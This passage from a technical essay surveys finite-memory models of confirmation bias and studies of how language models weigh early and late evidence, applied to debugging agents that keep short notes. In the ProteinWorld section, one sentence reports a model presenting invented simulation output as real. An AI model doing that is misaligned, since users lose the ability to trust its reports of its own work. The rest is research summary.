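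If this bias is strong enough, it can lock a learner into the wrong hypothesis permanently. Suppose signals are 75% accurate and q is 0.5. A learner that favours the wrong hypothesis receives a supporting signal 25% of the time and misreads half of the other 75% as support, so it perceives support 62.5% of the time and its confidence tends to grow. A learner that starts at even odds ends up certain of the wrong hypothesis in about 13% of cases, however much evidence it receives. One that starts out 75% sure of the wrong hypothesis does so in 48%. With signals of the same accuracy, a learner whose q is no more than a third always finds the truth in the end.

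This threshold of one third comes from the same formula as the threshold in Fryer and colleagues' model, with q in place of the share of ambiguous signals. One learner might misread half of all contrary signals, while another forgets which half of its signals were ambiguous. Once they favour a hypothesis, the two build up statistically identical records, so an agent's stubbornness alone cannot show whether limited memory caused it.

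Changing what the two learners store distinguishes them. If the learner that forgets keeps its ambiguous signals marked as ambiguous, its bias disappears. This does not help the learner that misreads, because it misinterprets the evidence before storing anything. It needs a second reader that does not share its hypothesis to recheck the original evidence. By analogy, a larger context window will not help an agent that misreads a failed test while the full output is in view.

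Rabin and Schrag also calculated how far to trust such a learner's opinion. With 60% accurate signals and q = 0.5, there is a 27% chance that after 50 signals the learner favours a hypothesis that an observer would judge probably false, if the observer knew about the bias and saw only the learner's tally of perceived signals. A learner that has recently changed its mind tends to be underconfident instead, because it had been misreading evidence that supported its new view.

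Rabin and Schrag illustrate the mistake with a teacher marking an unclear exam answer. The teacher can reasonably use what they know about the student to interpret the answer. But it is a mistake to then treat the grade, rather than the answer itself, as further evidence of the student's ability, because the grade already reflects the teacher's opinion.

Debugging notes also contain both evidence and interpretations. "The second request took 900 milliseconds" is evidence, while "the second request confirmed the cache fault" is an interpretation. An agent needs interpretations to decide what to do next, and they take up less space than logs. But if the notes contain only the interpretation, the agent may later count it as additional evidence for the hypothesis it was based on. Keeping the raw result helps only if the agent rereads it and counts it once.

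### Starting over after a surprise

A learner can also favour its starting belief without misreading any evidence. In *Selective Sampling with Information-Storage Constraints*, Jehiel and Steiner (2019) study a learner that can draw any number of signals but remembers only the latest. After each signal, it either gives the answer that the signal supports or discards the signal and draws another.

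Suppose A has a starting probability of 2/3 and signals are 90% accurate. A learner that always answers after one signal is right 90% of the time. It can do better by drawing again when the first signal is a b. If the second signal is also a b, the learner still answers B. If the second is an a, the two signals cancel out and leave the starting odds of 2 to 1 in favour of A, so the learner is right to switch to A. Drawing again after an a makes the learner less accurate, because it might switch to B when A is still more likely.

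If the learner rejected every b, it would always answer A and be right only two thirds of the time. Under Jehiel and Steiner's formulas, the best rule accepts every a and accepts a b with probability 0.65. When the learner answers B under this rule, it is right 86.4% of the time, and it would be right equally often if it started over at that point. Jehiel and Steiner prove that under the best rule, the learner never gains by starting over instead of giving its final answer.

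This bias is optimal given the limit on memory, but in the example it raises overall accuracy only from 90% to 90.6%. Accuracy rises to 93.3% when A, the hypothesis the learner initially favours, is true, but falls from 90% to 85.3% when B is true. A larger memory does not remove the asymmetry. Jehiel and Steiner extend the result to learners with several memory states, like Wilson's but free to choose when to stop, and these learners are also right more often when the initially favoured hypothesis is true.

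The result holds only if restarting does little to reduce the value of a correct answer. In the example, if each new draw reduced that value by more than about 9%, the best learner would accept its first signal whatever it was. Each draw also has to be independent of the last, and Jehiel and Steiner acknowledge that repeated reasoning may repeat the same error.

An agent can develop a similar bias if it reruns a test only when the result contradicts its hypothesis, and records only the final result. This is reasonable when tests sometimes fail at random and the agent can keep only one result. If it has room for both, leaving out the first discards evidence. And if the model misinterprets the test's output, it will probably make the same mistake when the test is rerun.

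### Choosing evidence that leans the same way

*The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) models a learner who chooses a source before each observation, much as a reader chooses a newspaper. Each source answers yes or no, and some are closer to one hypothesis than to the other. When the odds are even, a neutral source minimises the chance of a wrong answer. As the learner becomes surer of one hypothesis, the best source is one closer to it.

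This works because a source very close to a hypothesis nearly always answers yes if the hypothesis is true. It may also often answer yes if the hypothesis is false, so a yes is weak evidence for the hypothesis, but a no is strong evidence against it. Compatible tests in Wason's number puzzle can refute a guess for the same reason.

If the learner chooses its sources in this way, its belief after n observations is

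½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4p(1 − p)cⁿ))

Here p is the starting belief, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that increases as the two hypotheses get harder to tell apart. The sign is plus if the latest answer was yes and minus if it was no. The formula doesn't include any earlier answers, so the learner can forget them.

With even starting odds and c = 0.854, the belief is 69% or 31% after one observation, 76% or 24% after two, and 95% or 5% after ten. A learner at 69% that then gets a "no" drops to 24%. At 95%, it has less than a 1% chance of getting a "no", but a single one would lower its belief to 5%. This learner is biased in what it looks for but shows no lock-in, whereas Wilson's learner in an extreme state would probably ignore the same contrary answer.

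The learner saves less memory than it first appears to, because it must also count its observations. In Hellman and Cover's problem, that count would use up memory states. Brody and colleagues also show that the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of observations, but they compare this with a learner restricted to one weak source, which answers yes 58% of the time under one hypothesis and 47% under the other. Some of the advantage may therefore come from having better sources, not from preferring those that agree.

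The strongest assumption Brody and colleagues make is that sources follow the mathematics of quantum probability, in which two sources need not have a joint probability distribution and the order in which the learner consults them can change what it should conclude. They argue that human judgement has this feature. The assumption fits most debugging poorly, because reading a log file does not normally change what a test would have shown. They also assume that no source is deceptive.

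Under those assumptions, choosing evidence that agrees with a current belief is optimal. An agent does the same when it writes its next search query from the hypothesis in its notes. The query is a real test if it would return an error report were the hypothesis false. If it would return supporting documents either way, the agent learns nothing from them and should not become more confident.

### Relying on an earlier choice

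*Recurrent neural networks with imperfect memory show confirmation bias* (Maechler, Soni and Stocker, 2026) describes networks that learned their bias through training. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Maechler and colleagues limited its memory by adding random noise to every artificial neuron at every step. The network received a series of samples, reported which side of a boundary their underlying average was on, and then estimated that average. Training rewarded only the accuracy of the estimate and did not penalise a network for contradicting its earlier choice.

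Networks with access to their own choice learned to rely on it, which shifted their estimates towards the side they had chosen. They were still more accurate than networks without this access. Maechler and colleagues interpret the choice as a compressed memory that preserves some of the information noise would otherwise destroy.

A simplified case shows how this can help. Suppose the average is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and by the time the learner gives its estimate, noise has erased everything except its earlier choice of "positive" or "negative". Without a record of that choice, its best estimate is 0, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.2. If the choice is right 90% of the time, the best estimate is 1.6 on the chosen side, and the typical error falls to 1.6. But in the 10% of cases where the choice was wrong, an estimate of 0 would have been closer.

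The bias is therefore useful on average, given the noise, though the experiment does not prove that the networks found the best possible strategy. The bias would be a mistake if the learner still had clear evidence but let its old choice override that evidence.

By analogy, an agent whose summary gives a conclusion without the reasons is often right to act on that conclusion. The Pi agent, whose digest lacked even the conclusion, went wrong. But an agent that trusts its summary will also carry forward a wrong conclusion, and without the reasons it is less likely to notice the error.

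## Do the theory's conditions hold for an agent that keeps written notes?

Wilson's learner has a handful of memory states, cannot tell how long it has been working, and decides between two hypotheses, one of which stays true throughout. It also follows the best rule available to it. An agent that keeps written notes differs on every point. Most of these differences remove the reason for ignoring evidence, but a few still allow it.

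### How much a short note can hold

The limit on accuracy becomes harmless at a very small memory size. With signals that are right 60% of the time (ρ = 0.6), Hellman and Cover's formula gives a learner with 21 memory states a long-run error of

1 / (2.25¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.03%

A memory with 21 states holds less than 5 bits. If an agent can carry forward a note of 256 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000, then each token can hold log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits and the whole note about 4,250 bits. Most token sequences are gibberish, but even if readable English allowed only one bit of choice per token, the note would hold 256 bits.

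Even if signals are right only 51% of the time, the same accuracy requires 204 states, which still fit in 8 bits.

The best 21-state learner has extreme states that it is slow to leave, but it reaches one only after receiving ten more signals of one kind than of the other. A Bayesian would be 98.3% sure by then, so ignoring a few contrary signals does little harm.

With a few more bits, the agent doesn't need to approximate. When all signals are equally strong, the exact odds depend only on how many more signals favour one hypothesis than the other. After 1,000 signals, that difference is one of the 2,001 whole numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, which fits in 11 bits. A note such as "cache 512, query 488" is enough. An agent that updates this tally correctly is a Bayesian, and the order of the results doesn't affect its beliefs.

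An agent's choice of what to store matters far more than how much space it has. Leung (2020), in *Learning in a Small/Big World*, compares a well-designed memory with one that keeps the last few raw signals. The raw memory holds log N / log S signals, where N is the number of memory states and S is the number of different signals that could arrive. A test log can take so many forms that a 256-token note cannot hold even one 500-token log, though it can hold a tally of thousands of results.

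Storage limits alone therefore do not force an agent to be biased when it is comparing two known hypotheses using results of known strength. If such an agent is biased toward its first hypothesis, the cause must be how it reads the results or writes the note.

### A learner that knows the step number

Hellman and Cover's limit applies only to learners whose rule stays the same throughout the task. Berg and colleagues recount that in 1969 Cover described a learner with four memory states whose rule changes with the step number and whose error approaches zero.

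Under one such rule, the learner divides the stream of signals into blocks and checks whether one block is all h, the next all l, and so on. If a block passes its check, the learner sets its answer to H or L to match. Otherwise it keeps its old answer. It has to remember only its current answer and whether the current block has passed so far, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 states. It uses the step number to work out where each block ends and which signal to check for.

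The blocks grow longer over time. For ρ = 0.6, the kth pair is just long enough that a run pointing to the truth has a probability of about 1/k, which gives a run pointing to the wrong hypothesis a probability of about 1/k^1.8. Correct runs never stop occurring because the sum of 1/k over all k is infinite, while wrong runs eventually stop because the sum of 1/k^1.8 is finite. From some point on, the learner is therefore always right.

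This is very slow. By the thousandth pair of blocks, the learner is waiting for about 14 identical signals in a row and has already received more than 20,000. Such a guarantee is of little use to an agent with 200 steps.

A more practical use of the step number is to make first impressions much less influential. After a single h, the three-state learner's belief in H is 69.2%, but a learner that knows it is at step 1 should be only 60% sure. A contrary signal then brings it back to even odds, so it should return to the middle state at once instead of waiting for twenty contrary signals. It can become slower to change state later, when its state rests on more evidence.

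Many harnesses give the agent a clock by showing it a step number, a remaining budget or timestamped logs. If the harness shows nothing, the agent can count steps itself. Berg and colleagues put the memory a clock needs at about log n bits for n signals, or 10 bits for 1,000 steps. Chandrasekaran (1970), in *Finite-memory hypothesis testing*, objected that supposedly optimal small-memory learners contained hidden elements that consume memory. That is a good reason to leave clocks out of the mathematics, but an agent whose harness prints the step number still has a clock.

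Most of the theory assumes independent signals, but successive results in a debugging session often depend on one another. This dependence does not by itself restore the limit. Koplowitz (1979), in *Finite memory hypothesis testing with dependent samples*, showed that for a class of dependent signals, three states are enough to settle a choice between two hypotheses, and m + 1 states are enough for a choice among m.

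### Learners without a coin

Wilson's learner leaves an extreme state at random. A language model usually has a source of randomness, because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. Some operators turn this randomness off to make runs repeatable.

An agent that cannot randomize loses little. With 40 states, Hellman's learner that responds to every signal has the same 0.03% error as the best 21-state learner that can randomize, so it needs less than one extra bit of memory. The order of the signals does not affect it until it reaches its top or bottom state. After that, it favours late evidence, because it cannot record further signals in the same direction while it is in that state.

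The loss is larger when one hypothesis makes a result nearly certain. Suppose a test passes 99.9% of the time if the cache is at fault and 40% of the time if the query is. For large memories, each extra state divides the error of the best learner with a coin by about 39. Berg and colleagues' limit implies that each extra state divides the error of a learner without a coin by at most about 2.2. To reach the same error, the learner without a coin therefore needs at least four and a half times as many states, which comes to a little over 2 extra bits. A note with hundreds of bits has ample room for them.

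### When the truth changes

An agent changes the facts as it works. For example, once it repairs the cache, "the cache causes the error" is no longer true. Other programmers may also edit the same code, and a service that was down may come back.

Monte and Said (2013), in *The Value of (Bounded) Memory in a Changing World*, let the truth switch between H and L with a small probability α (alpha) at each step. The learner tries to match the truth at every step and not just at the end. For three memory states, they prove that the best probability of leaving an extreme state on a contrary signal is

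√( 2α / ((1 − 2α) ρ(1 − ρ)) )

as long as this is below 1. Their proof covers learners that treat H and L alike and never move against a signal. For ρ = 0.6, the learner should leave on 3% of contrary signals if the truth changes once in 10,000 steps on average, on 9% if it changes once in 1,000, and on 29% if it changes once in 100. If the chance of a change is above about 10% per step, the learner should respond to every signal.

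When the chance of change per step, α, is at least ρ(1 − ρ), a learner that copies the latest signal does as well as a Bayesian with perfect memory. This threshold is 24% for ρ = 0.6 but only 9% for ρ = 0.9, because one accurate signal outweighs everything older. For ρ = 0.6, when α is between about 16% and 24%, a Bayesian would do better than the copying learner, but adding a third memory state doesn't help. In part of that range a fourth state does help, so an experimenter who enlarges an agent's memory slightly and finds no benefit cannot conclude that memory doesn't matter.

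Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, study a learner that also stops receiving evidence when it gives up on an option. It chooses between a safe action, which teaches it nothing, and a risky one, which has a payoff of 1 in good times and -1 in bad times. Good and bad times switch with probability 0.001 per step. The learner ignores all but the strongest signals, responds to each of those immediately, and occasionally retries the risky action after giving it up. With five memory states, it averaged more than 0.4 per step, while a learner that always knew whether times were good or bad could expect 0.5.

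Halpern and colleagues conclude that it is clearly not optimal for extreme states to be hard to leave when the truth can change. Monte and Said's formula qualifies this conclusion, because their three-state learner still ignores 91% of contrary signals at the same rate of change. But the two models have different signals and payoffs, and Halpern and colleagues found a simple rule that approaches the optimum as memory grows, not the best rule for a given number of states.

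In *Bounded memory in a changing world*, Chatterjee, Guryev and Hu (2022) model a truth that changes over time and, as in Wilson's model, a single decision at a random time. They connect the problem to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. This habit is closer to relying on recent evidence than to clinging to a first impression.

For most agents, the facts change at moments they could recognise, such as just after an edit. A good note-keeper would then reconsider only the affected conclusions. None of the theory's learners can do this, because they receive no signal that anything has changed.

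### More hypotheses than memory can track

A program error usually has more than two possible causes. Leung studies a learner with K hypotheses and N memory states, and calls the problem a small world if K/N is small and a big world otherwise.

In a small world the learner does nearly as well as a Bayesian. Leung and Hellman both reach this result with a star-shaped memory, which has one branch of states for each hypothesis. Evidence for the current hypothesis moves the learner outwards along its branch, and evidence for any rival moves it back towards the centre. In Leung's version, evidence for a rival moves the learner back only some of the time, so it doesn't switch branches too readily. The error shrinks exponentially as the number of states per branch grows. The learner tracks one hypothesis at a time, and when it gives that hypothesis up, it has no record of which rival did best.

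In a big world it can be best to ignore some hypotheses. Suppose a learner has three memory states and faces three equally likely hypotheses. There are three possible signals, each favouring a different hypothesis by a likelihood ratio of 1.5 over either rival. If the learner gives each hypothesis one state and always moves to the state for the hypothesis that the latest signal favours, it is right 42.9% of the time. If it ignores the third hypothesis, it can use all three states to separate the other two. It is then right 69.2% of the time when one of those two is true and never when the third is true, for an average of 46.2%. In this example, ignoring a hypothesis improves average accuracy whenever the likelihood ratio is below 3.

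The advantage grows with the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and ten memory states, Leung's results imply that ignoring half of the hypotheses beats tracking all ten symmetrically unless each signal favours the truth by a ratio of more than about 8.7. The learner does best to ignore hypotheses that are improbable at the start, matter little, or are hard to tell apart from another. It never adopts a hypothesis it ignores, whatever the evidence, so it is locked in more completely than any learner in Wilson's model.

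Memory size can also change which hypotheses the learner ignores. In one of Leung's examples, a learner with one memory state always gives the answer that was most probable at the start. A learner with two states ignores that answer and uses its memory to separate the other two answers, which are easier to tell apart. The two learners start with the same beliefs and receive the same evidence, but they never agree.

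By this measure, an agent with written notes is nearly always in a small world. A star-shaped memory with a million branches of 20 states each takes up 25 bits. A program with 10,000 functions gives only 10,000 hypotheses if exactly one function is faulty, but 2^10,000 if any combination might be, which is far more than the roughly 2^4,250 different notes that 256 tokens allow. Problems of the second kind exist, but programmers rarely treat them as one choice among all the combinations. They test functions separately, and a note can store the results separately for each function.

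### The best case for the theory

These calculations assume that the agent uses its note efficiently. Agents write notes in ordinary language, and a phrase such as "likely a cache fault" may distinguish only three or four grades of confidence. If a note can record a hypothesis only as "ruled out", "unlikely", "unclear", "likely" or "confirmed", the memory has five states for each hypothesis, however long the note is. With ρ = 0.6, the best five-state learner is wrong 16.5% of the time.

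Rewriting such a note can erase evidence in the way Wilson describes. Suppose "likely" means 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the next result favours the rival hypothesis by 1.3 to 1. The odds fall to about 3.1 to 1, or 75%, and "likely" is still the best word. If the agent writes "likely", deletes the result, and reads the word as 80% again at the next step, the result has no effect on its belief. Six such results in a row should lower the belief to 45%, but the note would still read "likely". This agent would do worse than Wilson's learner, which occasionally leaves its state.

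An agent could avoid this by keeping a tally, but a tally requires knowing how strong each result is. In the theory, the learner knows ρ. A debugging agent seldom knows how probable a particular stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error) would be if the cache were at fault. A count such as "three results for, two against" gives a decisive test and a vague hint the same weight. The agent may reasonably write a loose phrase rather than invent a number.

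Open-ended hypotheses are a bigger problem for note-keeping. A tally of the evidence for the cache and query hypotheses is a perfect summary only while those are the only candidates. If the agent later suspects that two servers' clocks disagree, it needs timestamps from the original logs, which the tally does not contain. The agent would have to keep the full logs to be able to test any hypothesis it might think of later. A 100,000-token history is about 390 times as long as a 256-token note, so the note does not have room for them. This limit favours early hypotheses, because the agent chose what to keep with those in mind.

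This effect differs from the one in Wilson's model, where the learner has every hypothesis from the start but records its confidence too coarsely. The agent in this example may record its confidence exactly and still be unable to test a new hypothesis fairly. It can often recover by rerunning the tests, which takes time but no extra memory.

### An optimal rule that nobody taught the agent

The limit on accuracy applies to every learner with a given number of memory states and a fixed rule, but only the best of these learners are stubborn. A four-state learner that responds to every signal has as little memory as the best four-state learner, yet it is fickle. If we know that an agent's notes have few grades of confidence, we can therefore put an upper limit on its accuracy, but we can't predict which mistakes it will make.

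Developers do not train language models to follow Wilson's rule. They train them mostly to predict text and complete tasks, usually with far more than five grades of memory available. An agent could still learn something like the rule if its developer trained it on long tasks with very short notes and rewarded correct final answers. The noisy networks in Maechler and colleagues' experiment learned to rely on their earlier choices through roughly this kind of training. An agent that behaves like Wilson's learner without such training probably does so for another reason.

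Wilson's learner also reads its memory perfectly. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates the value a history could have for later decisions, the value that survives in the notes, and the value the agent gets from them. In one of its examples, two facts determine how to continue three linked projects. The smallest expected loss is 3/8 without either fact and zero with both. A note that records only the first fact could reduce the loss to 1/4. But an agent that uses a default plan whenever a fact is missing still has an expected loss of 3/8, so it gets no value from the note. More storage would help this agent only if the note supplied both facts.

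An agent may also forget that its note is incomplete. Wilson's learner allows for the limits of its memory, but the economics paper *Selective Memory Equilibrium* describes people who remember only some of their experiences and update as if nothing else had happened. An agent makes the same mistake if it reads three supporting results in its summary and takes them for the whole record. It can then be overconfident even when its note has plenty of room left.

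### Predictions that separate the theory from its rivals

Several explanations predict that an agent will favour its first hypothesis. Rabin and Schrag's learner misreads contrary evidence, and Fryer and colleagues' learner stores its guesses as facts. Halpern and colleagues add an explanation that doesn't require forgetting, in which each signal the learner reads reduces its payoff. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each signal read subtracts 0.01, a learner with ρ = 0.6 that decides in advance how many signals to read should stop after 11, so it uses only early evidence. An agent told to save tokens might behave like this.

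The table sets out where these explanations disagree with Wilson's.

| What the experimenter changes | If few memory states are the cause | If something else is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller note budget | Lock-in grows | No change if the agent misreads results or avoids the cost of reading them |
| A mixture of strong and weak evidence | The agent drops weak evidence first, on both sides | An agent that stores guesses keeps unclear evidence and counts it as support; one that misreads loses contrary evidence, strong or weak |
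| A longer expected task | The agent ignores a larger share of contrary results | No change if the agent misreads, or if it stops reading after a set number of results |
| A longer run, with the same expected length | Early evidence dominates short runs and late evidence dominates long ones | Early evidence keeps its advantage if the agent misreads or stores guesses; late evidence dominates if the harness deletes old text |
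| A visible step number | Early mistakes fade and fewer survive to the end | No change |

With two hypotheses, comparing notes of 256 and 4,000 tokens is a poor test of the first prediction. Both can hold an exact tally, so the theory predicts almost no difference between them. Lock-in should increase only when the note can record just a few levels of confidence. If an agent does worse with 256 tokens than with 4,000, the cause is probably lost detail, not Wilson's mechanism.

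The prediction about step numbers also needs care, because a learner with a clock may rarely change its answer late in a task, as Cover's does while it waits for ever longer runs. The experimenter should therefore check whether a wrong early answer survives to the end, rather than how often the agent ignores a single late result.

### One experiment for all five

A simulated repair task could test these predictions together. The fault is in either a cache or a database query, with equal probability, and the agent receives one test result at a time. Its instructions give the probability of each result under each explanation. After every result, the harness deletes everything except the instructions and the agent's note.

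The experimenter varies what the note may contain. Some agents must choose one label from an ordered scale of 3, 5 or 21 labels, others may write 256 tokens of free text, and a comparison group keeps its full history. The experimenter measures lock-in by comparing each agent's final answer with the exact odds in runs that begin with several misleading results. In the theory, an agent with 3 labels reaches an extreme state after one result, an agent with 5 after two, and an agent with 21 after ten, so lock-in should fall steeply as the number of labels increases.

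To vary the expected length, the instructions give the chance that the task ends before each result as either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The experimenter then looks only at runs that reach 60 results. Five consecutive results favour the cache, either at the very start or at the very end, and the other 55 are each equally likely to favour either side. With 60% accurate results and three labels, the best fixed rule gives sharply different predictions for the two groups:

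| Expected number of results | Rise in belief from five early results | Rise in belief from five late results |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 points | 9.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 3.5 points |

Given the same evidence, agents that expect a short task should be swayed by the late results, and agents that expect a long one by the early results. Misreading or a fixed effort required for reading seems unlikely to produce this reversal. Stopping some runs after 10 results and others after 200 would test the effect of actual run length separately from expected length. Agents could also be told the exact length, since Samaniego (1975), in *On testing simple hypotheses in finite time with Hellman-Cover automata*, adapted these learners to tasks with a fixed number of signals.

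Half of the runs display the step number. In another set of runs, the experimenter mixes results that have a likelihood ratio of 9 with results that have a ratio of 1.5, and records which results change the agent's label.

The experimenter should run the whole experiment twice, first with an ordinary model and then after training the model on the task with a reward for correct final answers only. If the pattern appears only after training, the theory describes the behavior that is rewarded when memory is small, but not what present agents do. If the pattern appears with three labels but disappears with 256 tokens of free text, then having only a few memory states can produce the bias in a language model but does not explain lock-in in agents that write ordinary notes.

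## How do language models weigh early evidence when all of it is still in view?

To judge the effect of a memory limit, we need to know how models treat early evidence without one. Researchers have measured this on tasks short enough to fit easily in the context window. Some models handle the evidence almost perfectly, while others stick to their first answer or give late evidence too little weight.

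### Models that calculate the correct belief

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models' beliefs with exact Bayesian answers. Their main task, ProteinWorld, has eight invented classes of protein and six experiments that help tell them apart. The prompt gives a starting probability for each class, the rules for how probable each result is, and all the results so far. The model states a new probability for every class, and a program calculates the correct ones. The researchers generated new names and numbers for each world, so a model could not rely on facts learned in training.

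They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all classes of correct probability × ln(correct probability / stated probability)

The measure is zero when the model's probabilities match the correct ones. Suppose there are two classes, with correct probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that assigns 50% to each scores 0.19, and one that assigns 99% and 1% scores 0.43. The measure therefore heavily penalises a model for nearly ruling out a hypothesis that the evidence leaves open, as an agent in lock-in does.

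None of the five open models was accurate when it had to answer immediately. By the end of a run, the models gave the right class over 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. Three of the five (two versions of Gemma 4, and Qwen 3.6) also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering. With this mode on, their divergence was close to zero however many results they had received, so they showed no first-impression effect. Their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

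ProteinWorld runs stop after six experiments, so the evidence on longer sequences comes from the game of 20 Questions, in which the model has to identify an animal. The game has no external set of correct probabilities, so Filbry and colleagues checked whether a model's overall belief matched the product of its own judgements about each separate answer. A model can pass this check and still be wrong about animals. With reasoning on, the larger Gemma model was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

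A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the probability of a result. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported invented output. When it could run Python code, it matched the Bayesian program.

### Moving one piece of evidence

Scientific results seldom come with stated probabilities, so a model usually has to judge how strong the evidence is. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The models then read results from related experiments and stated the probability that a direct test would support the hypothesis.

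To test for order effects, Igoe and colleagues placed one strong supporting result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten. The other nine results were uninformative and stayed in the same order. They calculated the effect as the belief when the strong result came first minus the average belief for the three later positions. They measured it in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of an odds ratio, so three decibans roughly double the odds. The last column of the table shows how much each effect would change a belief of 50%.

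| Model | Effect of coming first (decibans) | 95% interval | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 | 48.4% |

The order of evidence has little effect when all of it is still in view. GPT-5.6 Sol has no detectable preference for early evidence, and Claude Opus 5 gives slightly more weight to late evidence. This fits Xiao and Yu's finding that an order effect was detectable in only one model when they supplied all the evidence at the start.

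Reasoning reduced the first-impression effect by about half a deciban, both in Qwen3 and in a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained on the task. Another trained version, which outputs a probability directly instead of writing it out, made the most accurate forecasts but had the largest effect, at 1.01 decibans. A model can therefore forecast well and still depend on the order of its evidence.

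In the position test, nothing in the list contradicts the strong result. In a separate test of conflicting evidence, Igoe and colleagues paired a supporting result with an artificial refuting result of equal size. They compared the pair's effect with the combined effects of the two results when each was shown alone, averaging over both orders. The average difference was 7.5 decibans (a factor of 5.7 in the odds) for Qwen3 without reasoning, 2.9 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 1.6 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

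The models' main error on this benchmark was changing their beliefs too much after each result. Qwen3 without reasoning changed its belief by about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. Every other model also overreacted, although one of the trained versions came close to the right amount.

Order mattered more in *Elicitation Matters* (Lei and Cooper, 2026), which studied language models used as surrogates. In optimisation, a surrogate predicts the outcome of experiments nobody has run yet, with less effort than running them. The models saw a few points on an unknown curve and predicted its height elsewhere, without writing out any reasoning. Lei and Cooper revealed the same points in different orders and recorded the models' accuracy and the probability the models gave to the digits they wrote.

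The models' confidence first fell and then recovered as points accumulated. The fall came early when the most informative points came first, but when those points came last, the models stayed confident for longer while updating little. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, reaches the same final state whatever order the points come in, but the language models could end with different predictions. The prompts listed only the observed points, not the models' earlier predictions, so the order effect cannot come from the models sticking to an earlier answer.

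### Stubborn and forgetful models

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, designed a game that can detect both a first-impression effect and the opposite error. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player must name the 90% button. In each round, the game blocks up to three of the buttons so that a player cannot keep pressing a favourite.

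The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right about 61% of the time, and so was the best model. The optimal strategy would be right 67.8% of the time, and guessing 25%.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted a model of each player's choices that includes a memory weight β. When β is zero, every result counts equally. When β is negative, the player is stubborn, and the result from round u has the weight exp(β(u − 1)). At β = −0.1, the tenth result counts 41% as much as the first. When β is positive, the player is forgetful, and at round t the result from round u has the weight exp(−β(t − u)). At β = 0.1, the first result counts 41% as much as the tenth.

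Weak models often had β values far from zero, but some were positive and others negative, so there was no general preference for early evidence. The weight is also hard to estimate for players who choose almost at random. Stronger players, both humans and models, had values close to zero. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort, and more reasoning usually brought β closer to zero. It also helped the models use the evidence they had much more than it helped them collect better evidence. On average, the accuracy they lost by misjudging the results fell by 10.9 percentage points, while the accuracy they lost by choosing the wrong buttons to press fell by only 3.0.

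Guiomar and colleagues examined a game in which the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. The model, gpt-oss-20b, could see every earlier result. They compared its internal activity in each round with its typical activity when it chose each button. At high reasoning effort, the activity moved away from the pattern for C in round 12 and settled on the pattern for A from round 14. At low effort, it stayed closest to the pattern for C for the whole game. This is a single example, and the match between activity and choice is only a correlation. But the low-effort result resembles lock-in, and lack of space cannot be the reason because the record held only 15 results.

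### When a model sees its own first answer

All these tests varied the evidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) instead varied whether a model could see its earlier answer.

Kumaran and colleagues asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. It answered with a single letter and gave no reasons. They then sent a second prompt with advice attributed to another language model and asked for a final answer. The adviser was fictional, so they could set both its recommendation and its stated accuracy. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no recommendation, and its stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The second prompt showed the model's first answer in half of the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

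Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two letters, then removed its first answer from view. This design is impossible with people, who remember what they have just said. The researchers tested their main model, Gemma 3 12B, on 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of conditions.

The model changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the model changed its answer in 85.0% of trials with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Showing the model its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 21 percentage points. When the answer was visible and the adviser made no recommendation, the model never changed its answer.

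Bayes' rule gives how much the advice should change the model's confidence. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model's answer is correct fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1 (4 × 0.3/0.7), or 63%, so the model should keep its answer. The table shows how far Gemma's confidence in its first answer was above or below the Bayesian figure, in percentage points.

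| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | +0.1 | +21.0 |
| Agrees | +5.1 | +9.0 |
| Disagrees | −30.0 | +8.6 |

Seeing its own earlier answer made the model too confident in it, and disagreement lowered its confidence too much. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Even disagreement from an adviser with 50% accuracy, which provides no information, usually changed the model's answer unless the model's confidence was above about 77%. When the answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled out. In the larger Gemma 3 27B, they left an error of 0.7 points after opposing advice, so testing only that condition would have made the model look almost perfectly Bayesian.

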